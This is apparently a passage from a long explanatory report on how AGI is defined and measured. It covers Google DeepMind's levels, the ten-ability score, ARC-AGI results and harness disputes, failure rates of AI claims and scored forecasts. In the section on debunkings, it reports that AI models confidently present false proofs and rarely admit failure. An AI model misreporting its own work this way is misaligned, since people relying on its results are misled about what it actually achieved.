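Each level applies separately to narrow and general systems. A chess program can be superhuman as a narrow system, but a general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it or whether it is conscious. They also don't require the system to be in use, because a company might hold back a capable system for legal or safety reasons.

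Morris's scale is vague about breadth. A system that reaches the 90th percentile in mathematics and the 30th in bookkeeping has no obvious place on it. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scale treats generality as all or nothing, and propose five levels of it instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google paper that builds on Morris's scale, says the field still lacks the empirical grounding to measure progress.

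Superintelligence is the top of the same scale, a general system that outperforms everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. But some definitions of AGI already require superintelligence. One of the sample definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AI to perform every cognitive skill better than the smartest humans.

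A claim of superintelligence is even harder to test than a claim of AGI. An exam with an answer key written by people can show that a system matches its examiners, but not how far it surpasses them. Unsolved mathematical problems avoid this limit, because a computer can check a proof that no person could have found. There is no equivalent check for political judgement or business strategy. If an AI proposed a better economic plan than any human could, people might need decades to find out, and might still argue about whether the plan had caused the results.

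### The ten-ability score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt at a measurable definition. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the team used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human intelligence tests and which divides intelligence into broad abilities. They adapted the tests for ten of these abilities to AI. Each ability is worth 10% of the score, and only 100% counts as AGI.

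| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
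| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's full marks in mathematics mean only that it matched a well-educated adult in school subjects up to calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", so even a score of 100% would not predict how many jobs a system could do. The score also excludes physical skills.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes criteria for judging claims about AGI, an important strength of the definition is that psychologists fixed the ten abilities in advance. This prevents anyone from passing a system by counting only the abilities it is good at. But the definition doesn't settle whether a system can pass by answering prompts or must act on its own initiative.

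In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system with perfect marks in nine abilities but no capacity to store memories would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, even though it would be like a colleague who forgets every conversation overnight. This is a good reason not to read 57% as "57% of the way to AGI", but it is a weaker objection to the definition itself, which requires 100%.

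### Three verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

The claim that Astra is AGI is unproven under the definition in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI has its own test of professional work, GDPval, in which experts compare a model's output with that of people in 44 occupations, but EconoTimes notes that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra. OpenAI did report a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. That is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.7%, but it still leaves a lot of room for error in a system that is supposed to be highly autonomous.

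Astra meets at least the lowest level of AGI on Google DeepMind's scale. In 2023, Morris and colleagues also put ChatGPT at that level, which they called "Emerging AGI". They thought the "Competent AGI" level came closest to what most people meant by AGI. Astra is far past Competent at some tasks, since it can disprove conjectures that stumped mathematicians for decades. But to count as Competent AGI, a system must reach that standard on most of a wide range of tasks, and the scale doesn't specify which tasks.

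Astra probably isn't AGI by the ten-ability definition. Hendrycks and colleagues did not score it, but one weak ability is enough to fail, and the obvious candidate is storing memories. A model like Astra doesn't change as it works, so it relies on notes or saved records of its earlier reasoning. Reynolds regards such aids as a way to fake memory. If they don't count, Astra can't score above 90%, however good it is at mathematics.

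| Definition | Verdict on Astra | What someone would have to measure | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unproven | Unaided performance on a representative sample of paid work | Employers, or testers with access to real jobs |
| Google DeepMind's levels | AGI, at the lowest level or higher | Percentile among skilled adults, on an agreed list of tasks | Testers who can also recruit skilled people |
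| Ten-ability score | Probably not AGI | Every ability in the theory, including memory over days or weeks | Anyone with access to the model and the time to grade it by hand |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. The model's rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. These changes may have been innocent corrections, but they are a good reason to have someone other than OpenAI measure the model's performance.

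### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is the test that people most often treat as a sign of general intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce it with enough training data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. ARC Prize, which now runs the test, accordingly defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans.

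For years the puzzles were easy for people and nearly impossible for language models. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet responded that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Chollet disagreed with the many people who concluded that o3 was AGI or close to it. In the same announcement, he wrote that passing the test was not the same as achieving AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He said AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

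The later versions follow from that idea. ARC-AGI-2 has harder grid puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 24%. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. Chollet (2026) reports that people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

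That gap closed within months. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and in July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's result to better reasoning. In September Astra scored 62.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% by December. All these scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, and scores are higher with harnesses adapted to each company's models.

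| Test | Early result | Best in ARC Prize's *Results*, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2, adapted harness) |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what they let the model remember. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this badly understated what its model could do in practice. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that a fair comparison needs the same conditions for every company. Both are right, because a customer wants to know what the model can do with all its usual software, while a researcher comparing models wants to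 hold the software constant. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

With the adapted harness, Astra also finished 96% of levels in fewer moves than the median person who completed them, and used about half as many moves on average. This disproved ARC Prize's expectation that even an AI that solved the games would need far more moves than a person. The medians came from tests of about 500 members of the public. They exclude people who gave up on a level, so if anything the comparison favoured humans.

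Even so, ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It does believe that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. So failing the test can count against a claim of AGI, but passing it can't confirm one. Readers who see "99.9% on ARC-AGI" in a headline are likely to assume that it does.

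The name encourages that mistake. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) against naming programs after the abilities they hoped the programs would have. A researcher who calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show, and may mislead first himself and then others. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead, and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 understood something. A benchmark's name can likewise be replaced with a plain description of its tasks. Astra's score of 99.9% on "a set of unfamiliar puzzle games" is still impressive, but nobody would conclude from it alone that Astra could run a hospital.

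### Who is moving the goalposts?

Critics accuse AI companies of loosening the definition of AGI until their products meet it, and OpenAI's record strongly supports this accusation. OpenAI began with a demanding definition, and while a contract clause depended on the term, it agreed to let outside experts verify any declaration that it had reached AGI. Within months after the clause apparently ended, its president announced that AGI had probably arrived, without naming a test that Astra had passed. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

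Under the old clause, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because Microsoft would have lost valuable rights. It never did so, even in the years before the expert panel existed, which doesn't fit this account well. Brockman may simply believe what he said, and that belief was not absurd after a summer in which OpenAI's models had solved famous mathematical problems.

Sceptics face the opposite accusation, that they demand a harder test each time AI passes the last one. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. People stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, and the same later happened with Go and with fluent conversation. If sceptics can always ask for another test, no result can prove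 them wrong, and they could keep insisting that nothing important had happened even as a system became enormously capable.

But sceptics were right to change their minds about chess, since Deep Blue had shown that brute calculation was enough to win. A new standard is suspicious only if its author adopts it after seeing the result and gives no reason for it. Chollet has a good defence, because he announced in 2024 that he would keep looking for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test that defence. Faisal reports that it will target the ability to invent new ideas. If ordinary people can't do the new tasks either, ARC Prize will have raised its standard beyond the one Chollet set.

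The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics, has put some of his standards in writing. In 2022 he proposed five tasks and suggested that a single system would have to succeed at three of them to count as AGI. He also co-wrote the ten-ability definition, so it would be hard for him to reject a system that scored 100% on it. After Astra's release, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but said that success on ARC-AGI did not prove it was AGI. He mainly questioned how well its abilities would hold up in open-ended, real-world tasks.

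### What a testable claim looks like

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, about AI's performance on ten tasks by the end of 2027. A bet like this is much better than arguing about the definition of a word, because both sides commit before they know the outcome. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten.

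Even a written list can leave room for dispute. One of the ten tasks is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify. By the time Marcus wrote, Claude had done this for Fermat's Last Theorem, a much harder case than most. Whether that completes the task depends on how many proofs a reader thinks "arbitrary" requires.

A more precise claim would be, for example, that AI outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Unlike OpenAI's charter, this wording specifies that the comparison is with very good professionals rather than "humans", that physical work is excluded, and that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim. If the best tenth of tax lawyers still did better work than any AI, the claim would be false, even if AI had proved many theorems.

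Checking it would still be a huge job. Somebody would have to recruit strong professionals in hundreds of occupations, give them and the AI the same work, and have judges grade the results without knowing who or what produced them. Some work, such as running a company, takes years to judge. But people who disagree about AI could agree on this procedure in advance, and would then have to accept the outcome.

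A forecast of when AI will meet such a standard also has to state its conditions. For example, a forecaster might think there is an 80% chance that AI will meet it this century, and give 2060 as the median date if it does. The forecaster's overall chance that AI will meet it by 2060 is then only 40%, half of 80%.

Even a distant date needn't contradict Brockman's claim that AGI is already here. He could believe both that Astra is generally smarter than most people and that AI won't beat the best professionals in every office job for another 20 years. A headline that contrasts "AGI has arrived" with "Experts say AGI is decades away" may therefore describe a disagreement that doesn't exist.

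## How often the claims fail, and how often the doubters do

Nobody has measured how often claims about AI fail. Doing so would take a list of every claim, including the ones that held up, and no such list exists. Tao's wiki came closest, but it covered only Erdős problems and its data end in June 2026.

Even with a complete list, the failure rate would depend on whether one counts announcements or results. Weil's post of October 2025 covered ten problems, and OpenAI released 372 results a year later. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the later results are in a public repository with rules for revising papers, so outsiders can see which ones the company withdraws. By October 10 it had withdrawn three, Leech and colleagues report. One of the two announcements failed (50%), but only 13 of the 382 results did (about 3%). The 3% may well rise, because four days is too short to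 find every mistake.

People also disagree about what counts as a failure. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 described real break-ins, but outsiders can't check its figure of 80 to 90 percent. Counting every overstated or uncheckable claim as false gives a much higher failure rate than counting only the claims that proved untrue.

Failures are also easier to remember. A failed claim makes news twice, when the company announces it and when critics correct it. When OpenAI presented ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reminded its readers of Weil's claim from ten months earlier. The reminder was fair, but a reporter writing about a failed claim has less reason to list claims that held up.

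### Why startling claims fail, and when they stop failing

Weil's claim failed, while the largest mathematical claims of 2026 held up. Improved models alone would produce much the same change, so it isn't clear evidence that companies became more careful, although OpenAI did handle the unit distance proof much better.

Suppose an AI model produces 1,000 candidate results, of which 50 are true, and researchers announce every result that passes their check. The check passes all the true results and 10% of the false ones, so they announce 50 true results and 95 false ones, and about 66% of their announcements are false. If a better model produces 1,000 candidates of which 500 are true, the same check passes 500 true results and 50 false ones, and about 9% of the announcements are false. The failure rate falls even though the researchers are no more careful than before.

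This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. If a fraction t of the candidates is true, and the check lets through a fraction f of the false ones, then

share of announced results that are true = t/(t + f(1 − t))

| Candidates that are true | Announced results that are true, if the check lets through 10% of false ones | The same, if it lets through 1% |
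|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% |

A claim usually sounds startling because results of that kind have been rare, which means t has been low. Startling claims therefore fail more often than ordinary ones, even under the same check. If AI improves faster than people expect, claims can keep sounding startling for a while after most of them have become true.

DeepMind's audit of Erdős problems suggests that only a small share of AI answers were right in December 2025. Of 200 answers that people could grade, five (2.5%) seemed correct, new and relevant to the intended problem. A reviewer who passed those five and 10% of the others would have passed about 25 answers, of which only about 20% were right. In the June 2026 round of First Proof, 17 of 39 solutions (44%) passed. If a reviewer had passed those 17 and 10% of the others, about 89% of the solutions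 they passed would have been right.

Better models explain only part of that difference. First Proof's questions were clear and new, so a solution could fail only if its proof was bad. Many answers in the DeepMind audit failed even though their mathematics was correct. Choosing a well-studied problem can therefore raise t as much as using a better model.

The value of f is harder to estimate, but experts evidently do let false proofs through. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented an internal model's attempts at the ten problems of the first round. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one proof the company had been confident about was wrong, though after hearing from experts it still thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct.

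A strong enough check can make even a very unlikely claim believable. Suppose that only one in 1,000 announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis is right, and that Lean and the other kernels together would pass one false proof in a million. A proof that passes is then about 99.9% likely to be right. It was reasonable to doubt Alpöge's note when it appeared and to believe it once other people had checked the code. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in July, when Alpöge announced that an AI model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about when a system of polynomials can be reversed. By the time Buzzard learned of it in London the next morning, other people had already verified it (Fortune, 2026).

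Better AI can also lower t. Anyone can now ask a chatbot for a proof of a famous conjecture, and people who can't judge the answer will post more false proofs than they could have written themselves. So t should be much lower for an amateur with a chatbot than for a number theorist who has spent months working with Claude.

### Early predictions

AI's reputation for broken promises goes back to its first two decades. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In July 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the Perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978.

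Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, to see whether this record is a good reason to discount today's forecasts. He agrees that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but finds that people commonly exaggerate it. In his best-known line, Simon predicted in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in several kinds of work, including some problem-solving and dealing with customers face to face.

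Marvin Minsky, another founder, may never have made a famous prediction attributed to him. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, but he vehemently denied saying it. The article gets some basic facts wrong, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and saying that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months.

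A 1972 survey is a better guide to what experts believed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while the largest group, 42%, correctly expected them to take more than 50. Muehlhauser also found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The founders' optimism is therefore weak evidence about later researchers' forecasts.

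### Forecasts that people have scored

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander scored the answers about seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that the experts had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six others. Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, and that panel did much worse. By the time Alexander scored it, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the panel expected. AI had reached some of them before the survey, and ChatGPT reached five more within about three months, though the experts had put them four to ten years away.

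Alexander suspects that many respondents named a delay that sounded reasonable instead of working one out. The wording of a question also greatly affected the answers. In 2016 the median predicted date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138.

One milestone was for AI to prove theorems as hard as those in the top mathematics journals. The 2016 panel's median forecast was 2066, and the 2022 panel's was 2037. If the unit distance proof of May 2026 counts, as Gowers's opinion of it suggests, those forecasts were 40 and 11 years too late.

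People with a good forecasting record did no better than AI experts at predicting AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Eighty were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events, and the other 89 were experts on various risks, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to be settled. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%.

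The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured. So their low forecasts for AI don't reflect a general pessimism about technology. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI helped to score, the median forecasts were mostly accurate or too low. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so many readers would have dismissed them as believers in the hype.

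| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

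The overestimate for SWE-bench Verified may be due more to flaws in the test than to weaknesses in the models. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, but OpenAI's later review suggests that they had.

The gap between forecasts and results widened in 2026. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the forecasters on the same panel, predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. A model reached 94% by September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on a par with the Millennium Prize problems, such as Navier–Stokes. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

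Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a pace between the old one and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when progress tends to multiply low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore comparable to one from 10% to 20%, but someone who adds the same two points to 10% will forecast 12%.

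By Todd's scoring, the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was also a little too fast, as events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it described. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

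These results are good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI from 2022 to 2026, especially on tests with clear scores, but much weaker evidence about the next few years. Someone who now doubles every forecast could be as badly wrong by 2030 as someone who had learned from the 1960s to discount every AI forecast would have been by 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. A particular announcement can also be false when forecasts are too low, as Weil's claim was in October 2025, when most experts were underestimating AI mathematics.

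### Debunkings that aged badly

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested leading AI models on the six problems of the March 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the contest, when the problems were too new to be in the training data. Earlier tests had mostly marked only the final answer, but in this one experienced olympiad competitors graded the whole proof. Each model tried every problem four times, and the first six models all scored under 5%.

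Petrov and colleagues later added five models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, and a new version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 30%. People still wrongly cite the result as every tested model scoring under 5%. Petrov and colleagues concluded that current models were "still far from capable" of rigorous reasoning at olympiad level, which was a fair description of the models they had tested. Four months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

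Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the March results "dismal" in their April 2025 post, *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*. Their main complaint was that the models almost never reported failure and instead confidently presented false proofs, whereas a person who can't solve an olympiad problem usually knows it. An AI researcher, Lucas Nestler, responded by accusing Petrov and colleagues of faking their results. As evidence, he posted a proof from OpenAI's o3, but it was also wrong.

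The economist Kevin Bryan made a stronger objection, that the models might score much higher with better prompts. Davis and Marcus replied that those who believed this had to prove it. In July, the researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang largely did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had averaged 13 points out of 42 in a standard test on the new International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Huang and Yang used a multi-step procedure to get it to solve five of the six, though they gave it hints on two.

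*Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026), by some of the researchers from the March test, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on that year's USA olympiad and 74% on questions from recent research. It also finds that models still frequently claim to prove false statements. The low scores were out of date within months, but the criticism of the models' honesty about their own failures still held more than a year later.

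Davis and Marcus made a bolder judgement about the gold medals in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Marcus, 2025). They called the scores "awfully impressive" but described as "pure fantasy" a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that there would be AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year. They pointed out that AI had by then proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, in 1996. Ten months after that article, an AI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive".

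Schmidt's forecast was not entirely right either, though it came too close to be called a fantasy. Mathematicians do more than solve problems posed by others, and Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August 2026 that the company's Astra model was not yet building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures.

The same post contained fair complaints that OpenAI had hired its own judges and published little about its method. Tao declined to comment on any competition result whose method the company hadn't disclosed in advance. Those criticisms did not depend on how good the model was, so later successes have not weakened them.

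Epoch AI (2025) was also cautious about the gold medals, but its reasoning has held up much better. Five of the year's six problems were of easy or medium difficulty, and the sixth was exceptionally hard. Both systems solved the first five and failed the sixth, so the results could not show how they would do on problems in between. This limited what people could infer from one contest, but it did not imply that AI would need many years to solve harder problems.

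Davis and Marcus's mistake is easy to make after any failed claim. Bloom was right about Weil's post, but GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős Problem 728 within three months, so anyone who had concluded from the post's failure that AI was far from solving Erdős problems was wrong. Brown said in August that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success "(yet)", apparently including some of the Millennium problems, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about five weeks later. A failed attempt is good evidence about one model using one method, but it becomes weak evidence about what AI can do as soon as a better model appears.

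Doubters sometimes narrow their claims, and the narrower claims can also fail. Gowers's distinction between lucky counterexamples and proofs that need a major new idea was reasonable in May. But by October, only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs.

### The doubters' best remaining case

Doubters have a much stronger case when they ask for evidence that companies hold. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed rests partly on redacted material, and outsiders can't check how serious the cryptographic weaknesses are. Companies also usually don't disclose the cost of failed attempts. When OpenAI put the cost of its ten August results at around $2,000, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compared this to a lottery winner mentioning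 only the price of the winning ticket.

Human guidance is another good reason for doubt. It matters much more for the Riemann proof, which took Alpöge months of work with Claude, than for OpenAI's October results, most of which reportedly took one prompt.

The doubters' strongest argument is that success on tests has so far had much smaller effects outside them. Models have broken through the hardest simulated company network, but nobody was defending it. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians weren't learning much from the solution. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results in the October release. One is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies,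 but the gain is so tiny that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon.

Aaronson thinks people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics becomes useful. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some of practical value. That is plausible, but it depends on people or AI models understanding those ideas, which takes far longer than checking a proof in Lean.

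The economic evidence is mixed. Spending on AI by companies and individuals has grown much faster than forecasters expected, and by the end of 2025 people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, when most forecasters had expected 4%. But revenue measures what customers pay, which can exceed what they gain, and Todd sees no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters predicted.
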